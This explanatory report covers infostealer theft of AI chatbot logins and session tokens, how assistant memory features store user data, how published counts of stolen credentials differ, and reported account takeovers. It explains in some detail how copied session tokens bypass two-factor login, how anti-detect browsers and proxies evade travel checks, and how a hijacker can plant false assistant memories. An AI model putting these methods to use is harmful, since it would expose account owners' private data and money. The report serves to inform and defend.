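# Stolen chatbot logins and the takeover of assistant accounts that remember their users

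## How assistant accounts are stolen and what they remember

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also called assistants, through personal accounts. In their first years, these assistants carried little from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 their makers have added memory, which brings facts and preferences from old conversations into new ones, so the account has become a store of information about its owner. Over the same period, criminals have collected logins for these accounts with infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords, cookies and files from a computer and send them to the malware's operator.

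In an account takeover, a hijacker uses such an account without the owner's permission. The hijacker has the password, a login token or the owner's unlocked device, and may be a stranger who bought the login or someone the owner lives with.

### From a download to a stealer log

Most infostealers need the victim's help to infect a computer. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) used a language model to work out what the victims of 53,896 infections from the summer of 2025 had meant to download. It was usually pirated software or a video game tool, such as a crack for Adobe Photoshop or a cheat menu for Grand Theft Auto V. Ten brands accounted for 34% of the infections, led by KMS, a Microsoft licensing system that piracy tools imitate. Distributors often tell users to switch off security software so that the program will install properly, and someone who already expects a cracked program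 to trigger warnings has little reason to object. The data cover only successful infections, so they show which lures worked but not how many people ignored them.

Infostealers also spread by means other than pirated software. *Threat Actors Deploy LummaC2 Malware to Exfiltrate Sensitive Data from Organizations* (2025), published in May by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an infostealer that had been on sale in Russian-language criminal forums since 2022. Its users spread it through phishing emails, counterfeit media players and fake "prove you are human" pages that get visitors to run a command. LummaC2 can run in memory without creating files on the disk, and its operator can order it to delete itself afterwards, so the victim may see no sign of the theft. The Justice Department reported at least 1.7 million identified thefts with LummaC2.

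The operator receives a stealer log, the bundle of data from one infected machine. Group-IB (2023), a security company in Singapore, lists the typical contents as saved logins, cookies, browsing history, bank card details and cryptocurrency wallets, and notes that the malware works non-selectively. The operator can therefore get someone's chatbot login without targeting chatbot users, because the malware takes it along with everything else in the browser.

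Buyers look for particular accounts later, once the stolen data is on the market. Okta, a company that sells login software, examined a batch of 5,871 logs that a seller gave away on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. Sellers give away such batches to attract subscribers. One folder came from a Windows computer in Israel whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. It contained ChatGPT session data from the user's third Chrome profile. Okta also found software that sorts through logs in bulk and lets a buyer pick out the tokens for AI services. According to Okta, the main attraction is that paid AI models are expensive and a thief can use them at someone else's expense. The buyer also gets the owner's conversations, even if they only wanted the models.

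### Passwords, second factors and session tokens

A stealer log usually offers two ways into an account, and they differ in how much stands in the hijacker's way.

The first is the saved password. A hijacker who uses it still has to go through the login page, where the service can require a second proof of identity, typically a code on the owner's phone. Without that code, the hijacker can't log in, which is why Group-IB recommended this protection, called two-factor authentication, to ChatGPT users in 2023.

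The second is the session token. After a successful login, the service issues a secret string, which the browser stores, usually in a cookie, and sends with each later request so that the user does not have to retype the password. *Session Management*, published by the US standards institute NIST, makes possession of this secret the condition for continuing a session. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, classes ordinary session cookies as "bearer" tokens, because whoever holds one can act as the logged-in user while it remains valid.

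A hijacker who loads a copied token into another browser therefore skips the login page and needs no password or code, because the service treats both checks as completed when the owner logged in. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack methods, describes this in *Use Alternate Authentication Material* as a way around some forms of multi-factor login. It has since added an AI-specific entry, *Web Session Cookie*, which says a stolen cookie may give access to chat histories and the private data available through AI tools, among other things.

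Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading a login token, but a hijacker can use the token without reading it. Most of the encrypted tokens in Okta's sample came from OpenAI. Many of the tokens Okta examined expire within an hour, but this offers limited protection because malware can also copy the longer-lived token used to produce new ones.

Still, a token in a stealer log does not always lead to a takeover. The token may have expired. The owner's employer may have spotted the leak and locked the account, or may accept connections only from known network addresses. Newer designs tie a token to one device so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere, though few services support them yet. Okta counted tokens whose expiry date had not passed, some of which may never have been used to break into an account.

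It is less certain how far thieves have moved from passwords to tokens. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes criminals shifting their priority to tokens during 2025, as the spread of second factors made a password alone less valuable. An earlier study, *DarkGram* (2024), suggests a market still dominated by passwords. It sampled 690 posts from Telegram channels that share stolen logins and classed 87.9% as offering user credentials and 12.1% as offering session cookies. The two studies could both be right if the market changed in between. *DarkGram* also classed posts only by their text and the names of attached files, which the researchers did not open for ethical reasons. A stealer log advertised for its passwords may well contain cookies too.

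A person in the same household needs none of this if the owner's laptop is unlocked with ChatGPT open in the browser, because the owner is already logged in.

### What a ChatGPT account holds

"Memory" can mean several kinds of stored material, and each gives a hijacker different opportunities. ChatGPT's memory features have the best-documented history, which the table traces using OpenAI's descriptions.

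| Kind of material | What it is | Where it comes from | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The stored conversations | Whatever anyone types in the account, with ChatGPT's replies | Until someone deletes the chat |
| Saved memories | Single notes, such as "vegetarian" | The user's request, or ChatGPT's own selection | Until someone deletes the note, even if the original chat is gone |
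| Memory summary | An overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalize answers | ChatGPT's synthesis of many chats, with any corrections from the user | Changes as ChatGPT updates it |
| Custom instructions | Direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should answer | Text entered in the settings | Until someone changes the text |
| Connected apps | Outside content, such as email in Gmail | The other service | Until someone disconnects the app, although chats that used the content remain |

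Chat history is the oldest and largest of these. ChatGPT kept conversations by default when Group-IB published its warning in June 2023, before the product had any memory feature. A hijacker at that time could read old conversations, but those conversations did not affect ChatGPT's answers in new ones.

That began to change in February 2024, when OpenAI started testing saved memories with a small group of users, as it announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). By September, it had extended them to free accounts. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could save a detail on its own. OpenAI gave harmless examples, such as a preferred layout for meeting notes and a toddler who loves jellyfish. Memories were stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat did not delete the memories saved from it.

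Saved memories depended on fairly strong cues, however, and they went out of date. A note about a trip in July, for example, would still be there in October. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a second memory mechanism, which it calls dreaming. This background process reads across past conversations and assembles a picture of the user. Users don't have to ask it to remember anything, and it can use details they mention in passing. Paying users received it first, and free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that drew only on recent conversations. Saved memories stay as they are until someone deletes them, but OpenAI says details from past chats can change over time as ChatGPT updates what is useful to keep.

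In June 2026, OpenAI released the third version, starting with paying users in the United States. It rebuilt the whole memory system around dreaming, which had previously supplemented the saved notes. The new system updates its record as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip once the trip is over. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to roughly a fifth of its earlier level, which made it practical to offer them the full system.

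OpenAI's demonstrations show how detailed ChatGPT's memory of a user can be. ChatGPT names the user's camera body, housing and two models of strobe when asked about a flash for underwater photography. When the same user asks for help with a work trip, it accounts for a strict need for air conditioning at night and a dislike of cramped seating when eating alone. When asked for takeaway food, it starts from the user's home neighbourhood. OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often the system gets a person right, but they do show the kind of detail it is built to keep, much of which nobody would think to enter on a settings page.

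The rebuilt system added the memory summary, a page where users can see an overview of this picture and correct it. OpenAI cautions in its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, including some from sources that it does not display individually. According to the same page, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can switch back to the older list of individual notes where OpenAI offers the option.

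If the owner of a stolen account has connected Gmail, the hijacker's chatbot session may expose the contents of a mailbox for which the hijacker has no login. The hijacker may also change what the assistant remembers, because the assistant now builds its memory from ordinary conversation. In 2024, a hijacker who wanted to plant a lasting false note would probably have had to ask the assistant to save it or write it in the settings. Now the memory may draw on any regular chat, including one the hijacker typed without thinking about memory.

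### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's earlier memory system for Claude, which some business customers still have, condenses a user's conversations into a single summary and refreshes it every 24 hours. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the replacement, introduced in August 2026, which saves short files on separate topics during the conversation. If a user mentions a changed deadline, Claude can use it in the next chat. Claude shares this memory with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations, according to *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

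By default, Claude saves nothing to memory about health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects. The owner can lift that restriction, but Claude won't save some items, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even on request. These protections cover only the topic files. An ordinary conversation about an illness remains in the chat history, where a hijacker can open it.

Google's assistant, Gemini, began learning from past conversations in August 2025, when Google announced the setting in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes one setting, on by default for adults with personal accounts, that determines whether Google keeps the chats, and another that lets Gemini build a profile from them. Users can also ask Gemini to save particular facts. Google's *Save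 info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example of a standing request for vegetarian recipes. In November 2026 Google began rolling out an editable memory summary, officially for paying adult users in the United States, although Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the country.

The larger difference is in the data Gemini can use from outside the assistant. According to Google's help pages, subscribers who opt in to Personal Intelligence let Gemini use their Gmail, calendar, documents, photographs, search records and YouTube history. Connecting these apps probably gives a hijacker less additional access than it would in ChatGPT, because Google uses one login for all its services and a stolen Google session may open the mailbox directly. The connection does save the hijacker time,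 since they can ask Gemini a question instead of reading through years of email.

### Whoever is logged in

All of these systems rely on the login to establish whose account it is, but a login shows only that someone presented the right credentials at a particular moment. NIST's standard forbids websites to treat an access token (which lets an application act on a user's behalf) as evidence that the user is present, unless other signals support it. It also requires services to repeat the login check periodically, in case the user has walked away from an open session. Monitoring for signs of fraud during the session is optional. NIST writes the standard for US federal agencies, so it does not bind companies that run consumer chatbots.

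Between login checks, the service treats whoever is logged in as the owner. It shows that person the stored conversations, tailors its answers to the owner's preferences, and accepts changes to the settings. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a study of how an attacker with stolen credentials could reconfigure someone else's assistant, reports that ChatGPT's custom instructions lack protection against unauthorized changes. The service also uses what the person types as information about the owner. If a visitor borrows the owner's laptop to ask which desserts are safe with a nut allergy, the assistant may start steering the owner away from nuts. A hijacker's questions can enter the record in the same way.

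## Counts of chatbot logins in malware logs

Most published figures on stolen chatbot logins come from security companies that monitor criminal markets. Their counts for OpenAI range from about 100,000 to more than 3 million, and one seller claimed to have 20 million. News reports tend to describe all of these figures as counts of stolen accounts, although the companies counted different things.

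An infected device is a computer from which malware has copied data. A stored login is a password or session token in that data, and one device may contain several for the same service. A valid login is one that the service would still accept. A hijacking also requires someone to pick out a valid login and use it to enter the account.

Counts of theft records, logins and infected machines can differ widely even within one dataset. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) covers thefts with the infostealer StealC between July 2025 and June 2026. Shadowserver, a non-profit that warns network owners about infections, received the data from the Dutch police. The data contained 29.5 million theft records, 9.9 million unique logins and 352,906 computer names, and a headline could truthfully use any of the three. The number of machines also depends on whether they are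 counted by computer name or by hardware identifier, of which there were 384,781. Shadowserver did not report how many of the logins were for chatbots.

### Group-IB's counts for 2022 and 2023

In June 2023, Group-IB reported 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins. The devices appeared in stealer logs offered on criminal marketplaces between June 2022 and May 2023. Sellers there list the web domains in each log and the infected computer's IP address, so a company watching the market can tell which logs include a ChatGPT login and roughly where the computer was.

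Group-IB's figure is therefore a count of infected devices. Two people with separate ChatGPT accounts who share an infected computer would count once, and one person with infected computers at home and at work would count twice. Group-IB nevertheless reported more than 100,000 compromised ChatGPT accounts in its headline.

According to The Hacker News, the Raccoon infostealer accounted for 78,348 of the devices, more than three quarters. Vidar and RedLine, two competing infostealers, accounted for most of the rest. India had the most infected devices, with 12,632, while North America had fewer than 5,000. The counts by location depend on both where the malware spread and where people used ChatGPT, so they don't show which country's users faced the greatest risk.

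The counting period begins almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because Group-IB searched a full year of marketplace listings. Nearly all the ChatGPT logins came from the second half of that year. Dark Reading's *100K+ Infected Devices Leak ChatGPT Accounts to the Dark Web* gives 2,766 logs for December 2022, more than 11,000 for January and 26,802 for May, the peak. SC Media later reported Group-IB's total for January to May as just under 96,000. Subtracting that total and December's logs from the full-year count leaves between 2,000 and 3,000 logs for the months before the release.

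Some of those early logs probably held logins for OpenAI's older products. *More than 36 million AI & gaming credentials compromised by infostealers* (2024), from the security company Kaspersky, supports this explanation because its count covers all of OpenAI's services and starts in 2021. Kaspersky found nearly 688,000 stolen OpenAI logins over three years. About 664,000 surfaced in 2023, leaving about 24,000 for the two years before.

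Group-IB (2024) published a second count, of more than 225,000 logs offered for sale between January and October 2023. Adding this to the earlier total would count January to May twice. With the overlap removed, Group-IB found roughly 230,000 logs over 17 months.

Group-IB emphasized that the number of infected devices with ChatGPT logins rose by 36% from January–May 2023 to June–October. Much of that increase was due to low counts at the start of the year. The June–October average was about 26,000 a month, slightly below the count for May, although October reached a new peak of 33,080. The monthly count grew about tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release and much more slowly after that.

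The malware behind the logs also changed. LummaC2 supplied 70,484 of the logs from June to October, while Raccoon fell below 23,000. A popular new infostealer or the collapse of an old one can change the count even if chatbot users behave as before.

Kaspersky's figure for 2023 is nearly three times Group-IB's total for the first ten months of that year. Both could be accurate, because Kaspersky counted login records, and one log may contain several. Kaspersky also included OpenAI services other than ChatGPT. It acknowledged in a footnote that its statistics might contain duplicates, because malware can steal the same login more than once and criminals can repost it.

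### The claim of 20 million OpenAI logins

On February 6, 2025, a user called emirking gave a much larger number on BreachForums, a forum for trading stolen data. The user said they had more than 20 million access codes for OpenAI accounts and invited interested users to get in touch. A number that large suggested that someone had broken into OpenAI itself.

The threat intelligence company KELA investigated and published *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) four days later. KELA reported that emirking had joined the forum less than a month earlier and had written only one other post, which claimed access to 50,000 stealer logs. Other users barely responded to either post. The OpenAI post was gone by the time KELA published, although emirking was still a member.

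Emirking had posted 30 logins as a sample, all for auth0.openai.com, an address used by OpenAI's login service. KELA searched for them in its collection of more than a billion records from infostealers and found all 30. KELA had obtained them from 14 sources, including paid Telegram subscriptions and collections that criminals had shared freely. The infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024 and involved at least five malware families.

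All 30 examples were already circulating in stealer logs, which would be unlikely if a thief had picked them from stolen OpenAI customer records. KELA concluded that most of the logins on offer came from a larger collection compiled from such logs. In 2023, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for Group-IB's findings, telling The Hacker News that the cause was ordinary malware on people's devices and not a breach of its systems.

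The sample is much weaker evidence about the other 20 million logins, because emirking chose it. If KELA had drawn 30 logins at random and matched them all, it could have been 95% confident that at least nine tenths of the collection came from infostealers. Thirty genuine logins also don't show that the seller had 20 million, or that the collection covered many different accounts.

For comparison, KELA reported that in 2024 it had collected more than 3 million compromised accounts of OpenAI users and 174,000 of Gemini users. The claimed 20 million would have been more than six times the number of OpenAI accounts this specialist company collected in a year.

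KELA's count of 3 million OpenAI accounts is surprisingly high. The company reported data from just over 4 million infected machines in 2024, which would mean about three OpenAI accounts for every four machines. Kaspersky (2024) put the number of infected devices in 2023 at nearly 10 million, or about 15 for each OpenAI login in its count for that year. ChatGPT gained users between the two counts, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

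Repeated records may be part of the explanation. KELA found the password "Chatgpt999" from emirking's sample in 11 stolen OpenAI logins with only 10 email addresses, so at least one login was there twice. KELA also collects lists of logins that criminals compile from many sources. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials*, KELA attributed at least 347 million of its nearly 2.9 billion credentials for 2025 to infostealers. If the OpenAI figure for 2024 includes logins from these lists, dividing it by the number of infected machines would be misleading.

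### How many of the logins still work

IBM (2026) announced in a February press release that infostealers had exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. According to the report behind the announcement, IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), none of the credentials that sellers posted still worked, an important qualification that the press release omitted. The credentials matched infections and leaked collections from 2024 and earlier.

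IBM's figure therefore describes the logins that sellers were advertising in 2025, many of which were old. It doesn't count that year's new victims or the accounts that a buyer could have opened. IBM also warned in the same report that criminals often exaggerate their successes. Still, someone may have used a login in 2024 even if it had stopped working by 2025.

A count based on passwords also misses some people entirely. IBM looked for stolen logins to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude. Hurley reported in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* that the researchers could not identify many of them, because some chatbots rely on another company's login. A stolen Google password may open Gemini, but a stealer log lists it only as a Google password. Password counts presumably also miss ChatGPT users who sign in through Google, since their browsers have no ChatGPT password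 to save. Low figures for Gemini, such as KELA's 174,000, may be due in large part to its use of Google logins.

Okta avoided part of the problem by searching for session tokens. Its batch of free logs from August 2, 2026, came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta counted the unique tokens for each provider, the machines they came from, and the tokens whose expiry date had not passed when the seller released the batch. The table gives its results for some providers.

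| Provider | Unique tokens | Unexpired on August 2, 2026 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 26 |

Anthropic's row lists 561 tokens from 404 machines, about 7% of the batch, because some machines had more than one. Only 164 of the tokens, or 29%, had not expired. Even if each of these came from a different machine, a buyer could have obtained an unexpired Anthropic token from fewer than 3% of the machines.

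An unexpired token may still be invalid, because the service can cancel it early. Okta wrote that a criminal would "in theory" try unexpired tokens first.

The Google and Microsoft rows cover all of each company's services, not just AI, so a Google token may belong to someone who reads Gmail and has never opened Gemini. Okta concluded that AI-related tokens were present on the majority of infected machines. However, only Google's row in its table reaches a majority, and that row doesn't measure how many people used an AI service.

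OpenAI is not in the table because it uses encrypted tokens, which Okta counted separately. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens and attributed most of them to OpenAI, but did not give an exact number or say how many machines they came from. It reported that 1,843 tokens had not expired, but that total also includes a related unencrypted kind, so the share of OpenAI's tokens that were still current is unknown. ChatGPT was probably much more common than Claude in these logs, but Okta's figures are not detailed enough to give OpenAI a row like Anthropic's.

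Okta described 24 stolen secrets as still valid. These were API keys, which let a program send requests to a company's AI models at the key owner's expense. A thief can use one to run up a large bill, but not to read the owner's chat history or memory.

Okta's percentages describe one set of machines on one day, and the batch is not a representative sample of stolen data. The seller may have kept fresher or more valuable logs for paying customers, and those logs would then contain a higher proportion of working tokens.

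This also helps explain why IBM found no working logins while Okta found many unexpired tokens. IBM looked at credentials that had circulated for a year or more, whereas Okta examined tokens on the day of their release and judged them by their expiry dates.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The best-known counts of OpenAI logins, in date order, are 101,134, 225,000, 3 million and 300,000, but they need not reflect a real rise and fall. Hurley reports that IBM, which counted the 300,000 in 2025, considered that volume consistent with the year before. KELA had counted ten times as many for 2024.

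SpyCloud (2026), another company that collects stolen data, reports 6.2 million, but that figure combines passwords with login cookies and covers AI tools in general. The table compares the main counts.

| Counter | Period | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-IB | June 2022 to May 2023 | 101,134 | Infected devices with a saved ChatGPT login |
| Group-IB | January to October 2023 | Over 225,000 | Logs for sale that contained ChatGPT logins |
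| Kaspersky | 2023 | About 664,000 | Login records for OpenAI services, possibly with duplicates |
| KELA | 2024 | Over 3 million | Compromised accounts of OpenAI users |
| IBM | 2025 | Over 300,000 | ChatGPT credential sets advertised for sale |
| SpyCloud | Annual report for 2026 | 6.2 million | Passwords and login cookies for AI tools |
| Okta | One batch, August 2, 2026 | 561 | Anthropic session tokens, from 404 machines |

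Criminals keep reselling the same data, so these counts could include the same theft more than once even if they all used one unit. SpyCloud also examined combolists, long lists of usernames and passwords that criminals compile to try on many websites. It found that 51% of the records overlapped with stealer logs it had already seen, according to Security Boulevard (2026). A login stolen in 2024 can therefore appear in a log that year, in a combolist in 2025, and in an advertisement in 2026.

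A theft can also take a long time to appear in any count. Kaspersky cautioned that logins stolen in 2023 might not surface until 2024. A company that dates logs by when they went on sale will get a different yearly total from one that dates them by infection, even if both hold the same logs.

The popularity of chatbots also affects the counts. In 2023, Kaspersky saw a 33-fold increase in stolen OpenAI logins, but its count of logs and infected devices fell by 9%. The most likely reason is that far more of the people whose devices were infected with infostealers now had an OpenAI account. More chatbot logins did end up in criminal hands, but the increase doesn't suggest that thieves had begun to target them.

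Comparisons within one company's data are safer if its method stays the same. Group-IB's monthly figures point to a steep rise after ChatGPT's release and slower growth later in 2023. IBM's comment to Hurley suggests little change between 2024 and 2025. No company in the table has published a series that runs from 2022 to 2026, so the trend over the whole period is uncertain.

The companies that publish these counts also have a commercial interest in the subject. Group-IB ended its 2023 announcement by inviting readers to request a demonstration of the monitoring platform that produced its count. KELA and Kaspersky recommended their own monitoring services to readers worried about stolen logins, and Okta recommended its product for detecting hijacked sessions. These companies can see into closed criminal markets because they sell this kind of monitoring, and outsiders cannot check the counts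 for duplicates without the companies' underlying records.

That is a reason to read the units and footnotes closely, but not to dismiss the figures. IBM disclosed that the 300,000 credentials it reported no longer worked, which made its finding less alarming. KELA cast doubt on a sensational claim, although its alternative explanation pointed to a threat it sells protection against.

### From stolen logins to entered accounts

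ChatGPT reportedly had 800 million weekly users when Hurley wrote about IBM's findings in 2026. IBM's 300,000 credentials equal about 0.04% of that number. KELA's 3 million would equal about 0.4% even if each were for a different, active account, which is unlikely. The figures come from different years and neither credential count covers every theft, so these percentages give only a sense of scale.

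Malware logs don't record what buyers do with the stolen logins, so these counts don't show how many of the people listed had their accounts hijacked. Some certainly did. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) describes a growing trade in stolen ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini logins, and OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) records a case in which hijackers used stolen Claude sessions.

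Malware logs cannot show how many of the stolen logins an intruder has used, rather than only offered for sale. The companies that run the chatbots are better placed to find out, because they can compare a list of stolen logins with their own records of when, where and from which device someone used each account. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was investigating the accounts exposed in Group-IB's logs.

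## Reported takeovers and what the hijackers did

Reports of individual incidents show more about what hijackers do than log counts do, but most are incomplete. Some began when an owner noticed something odd, and others when researchers found stolen files or malware but could not see what the thieves did next.

### Strangers' conversations in Chase Whiteside's history

One Monday in January 2024, a ChatGPT user named Chase Whiteside asked it for clever names for the colours in a palette. When he came back moments later, his history contained several conversations he had never had. He used ChatGPT heavily and had seen nothing unusual the night before. He sent seven screenshots to the technology news site Ars Technica.

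In one conversation, someone who seemed to work with a pharmacy's prescription drug portal was trying to fix a problem with it and had typed in the store number and several usernames and passwords. Other conversations included the name of a presentation, details of an unpublished research proposal and a programming script. They appeared to come from people with no connection to each other.

OpenAI attributed the unfamiliar conversations in Whiteside's ChatGPT account to a takeover, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024). Ars Technica had first reported that ChatGPT was leaking private conversations, a reasonable suspicion because a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats the previous March. Whiteside logged in from Brooklyn, but OpenAI found successful logins from Sri Lanka during the period when someone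 there created the conversations. It said the pattern matched a "pool" of accounts that an outside community or proxy server uses to give people free access. In a further statement, quoted by Candid.Technology, OpenAI said that a "bad actor" had used Whiteside's login and that the chats came from this misuse.

Whiteside changed his password but doubted the explanation. The old password had nine characters, including capitals and special characters, and he said he had used it elsewhere only for a Microsoft account. He also said the strangers' chats had appeared all at once, during a short break.

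A strong password is little evidence against a takeover, since an infostealer copies it as easily as a weak one. The timing is harder to explain because people sharing an account would normally add chats one after another, although Whiteside might have seen them all together if his browser had only just refreshed the list. OpenAI's explanation depends on login records that outsiders cannot check, and the company had an interest in ruling out a fault in its own product. But a leak would not explain the Sri Lankan logins, and Ars Technica concluded that its first suspicion was probably wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 657* still calls the takeover "alleged" and lists a single news report as its source.

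If OpenAI was right, Whiteside noticed the intruders because they used the account normally and left their chats where he would see them. He would have had little chance of noticing someone who only read his old conversations. At the time, ChatGPT didn't offer him two-factor authentication or a list of recent logins.

The people who used the pool also put themselves at risk. The pharmacy passwords became visible to a stranger in Brooklyn, and the person who typed them may not have known that the free service ran on someone else's account.

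OpenAI only began testing saved memories the following month, so the strangers' chats probably did not affect ChatGPT's answers to Whiteside. Today, ChatGPT could add details from such chats to its memories of him.

### Resale and free computing

Whiteside's intruders apparently wanted to use a chatbot and had no particular interest in him. The trade in stolen access that Okta investigated in 2026 suggests the same motive. According to Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, sellers openly advertise session tokens and "checker" programs that test which tokens still work. The buyer loads the token into an "anti-detect" browser, which helps get around security controls, and can send the traffic through a proxy server in a chosen location. This defeats checks for impossible travel, such as an account being active in Brooklyn and Sri Lanka within the same hour. A careful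 hijacker can therefore avoid leaving the clue OpenAI relied on in Whiteside's case.

Okta gives three examples of recent losses. One organisation ran up charges of nearly $1 million, a software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation that tests AI lost $600,000 in credits. Okta explicitly attributes only the last to a stolen API key and doesn't describe how the thieves got into the other two accounts. The financial losses revealed all three thefts. The architect, for example, opened a bill in April and found charges for unauthorized usage.

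These victims had accounts where heavier use costs more. Someone who pays a flat monthly price for ChatGPT would probably see no extra charge, but might reach their usage limit sooner than expected. The reported losses presumably attracted attention because they were unusually large, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a typical hijacking. When some AI companies detect this kind of abuse, they try to limit the damage by logging affected users out and removing their payment cards.

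Kirk found sellers offering AI subscriptions at discounts of 70% to 90%, and distinguishes account takeover from a second scheme, in which sellers collect free credits through fake sign-ups. A service called Poison Claude accumulated $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell access to Anthropic's models. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. These customers were using fraudulently obtained credits, but there is no sign that they entered anyone's personal account. A large market for discounted AI is therefore weak evidence of many takeovers.

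Hijackers may also want access that nobody can trace to them. Okta reports that investigators have documented attackers using stolen AI services in their own operations, and Kirk warns that this makes the source of an attack much harder to find. The attacker's requests would be recorded in an innocent person's account.

Okta found 44,791 tokens of one common type in its batch of stealer logs, most of them unrelated to AI, and 17.7% contained a name, phone number or email address in plain text. Even after such a token expires, it still links a person to a service, which could help a criminal write a convincing phishing message.

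### The theft of an OpenClaw assistant's files

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an assistant that runs on the user's computer. It keeps its settings and memory there as ordinary files, so a thief can copy them without logging in to an account.

In February 2026, the cybercrime intelligence company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken such files from a victim's machine. Paubox, citing BleepingComputer, dates the theft to February 13. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, one of the infostealers that stole the ChatGPT logins Group-IB counted in 2023.

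Hudson Rock published images of three of the stolen files:

- `openclaw.json` contained the victim's email address and a gateway token. With the token, a thief could connect to the assistant remotely if the victim's computer accepted outside connections.
- `device.json` contained the private key that the victim's device uses to sign messages, which might let a thief pass as that device.
- `soul.md` contained instructions on how the assistant should behave, including one to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading, organizing and learning.

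The malware also took AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, which Hudson Rock describes as memory files that "likely" contained daily logs of the victim's activities, private messages and calendar events. Hudson Rock inferred this from soul.md, which told the assistant to read and learn freely, so the assistant had probably recorded a lot. The inference is plausible, but Hudson Rock did not quote anything from the memory files to confirm it. Its description of the files as a "mirror of the victim's life" doesn't establish how much the thief learned either.

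The malware had no special component for OpenClaw. It searched generally for file types and folder names that often contain secrets, and according to Paubox it looked for words such as "token" and "private key". Hudson Rock gives ".openclaw" as an example of a folder name that the search covered, so someone may have added it deliberately, but the evidence for that is thin. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* suggests that criminals are actively hunting for OpenClaw secrets, but also notes that nobody designed this malware for that purpose.

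Hudson Rock expected infostealer developers to release dedicated modules for assistants like OpenClaw. Okta later reported that newer infostealers include rules for finding Anthropic and OpenAI API keys and the folders where known AI tools keep their settings.

Copying a memory file does not change the original, so to alter what the assistant remembered, the thief would have needed a way back into the computer, perhaps with the stolen gateway token. Hudson Rock did not report that anyone tried this or misused the files in any other way. It used its own AI system to assess what an attacker could do with them.

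### Browser extensions that take tokens or chats

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and many can read the pages their users visit. Between December 2025 and January 2026, security companies reported three groups of extensions that collected chatbot data. The details come from LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions*, OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* and a report by Koi Security.

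| Reported by | Extensions | Reach | What they sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX | 16 ChatGPT add-ons | About 900 downloads | ChatGPT session tokens |
| OX Security | Two AI sidebars | Over 900,000 downloads | ChatGPT and DeepSeek chats, and the addresses of open tabs |
| Koi Security | Urban VPN Proxy and related products | Over 8 million users | Chats from ten AI services |

The smallest group is the most relevant to account takeover. LayerX found extensions that offered to organize chats, export them or download ChatGPT's voice. When ChatGPT's web page sent a request to OpenAI, nearly all of them intercepted it, extracted the session token and sent the token to an outside server. Whoever ran that server could open the user's full chat history and any connected services, such as Google Drive or Slack. One extension accounted for 605 of the roughly 900 downloads, and two had none. According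 to SecurityWeek, the extensions were still available in the Chrome and Edge stores on January 26, 2026.

LayerX established that the extensions sent out the tokens and showed what a person could do with them, but it did not report whether anyone had used them. The extensions had so few downloads that the campaign may have ended before its operators gained much from it.

The two extensions that OX Security found were downloaded about a thousand times as often, but they copied conversations instead of login tokens. They imitated a legitimate product and asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, they copied the prompts and answers from open ChatGPT and DeepSeek pages and sent them out every 30 minutes. When a user removed one of the extensions, it opened the store page for the other. OX Security reported both to Google on December 29, and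 SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later reported that they were no longer in the store.

In March 2026, Microsoft described what appears to be the same campaign and reported activity in more than 20,000 organisations that use its business services. The download figure was therefore probably not made up mostly of fake or unused installations, but Microsoft did not say how many people's chats the operators had obtained.

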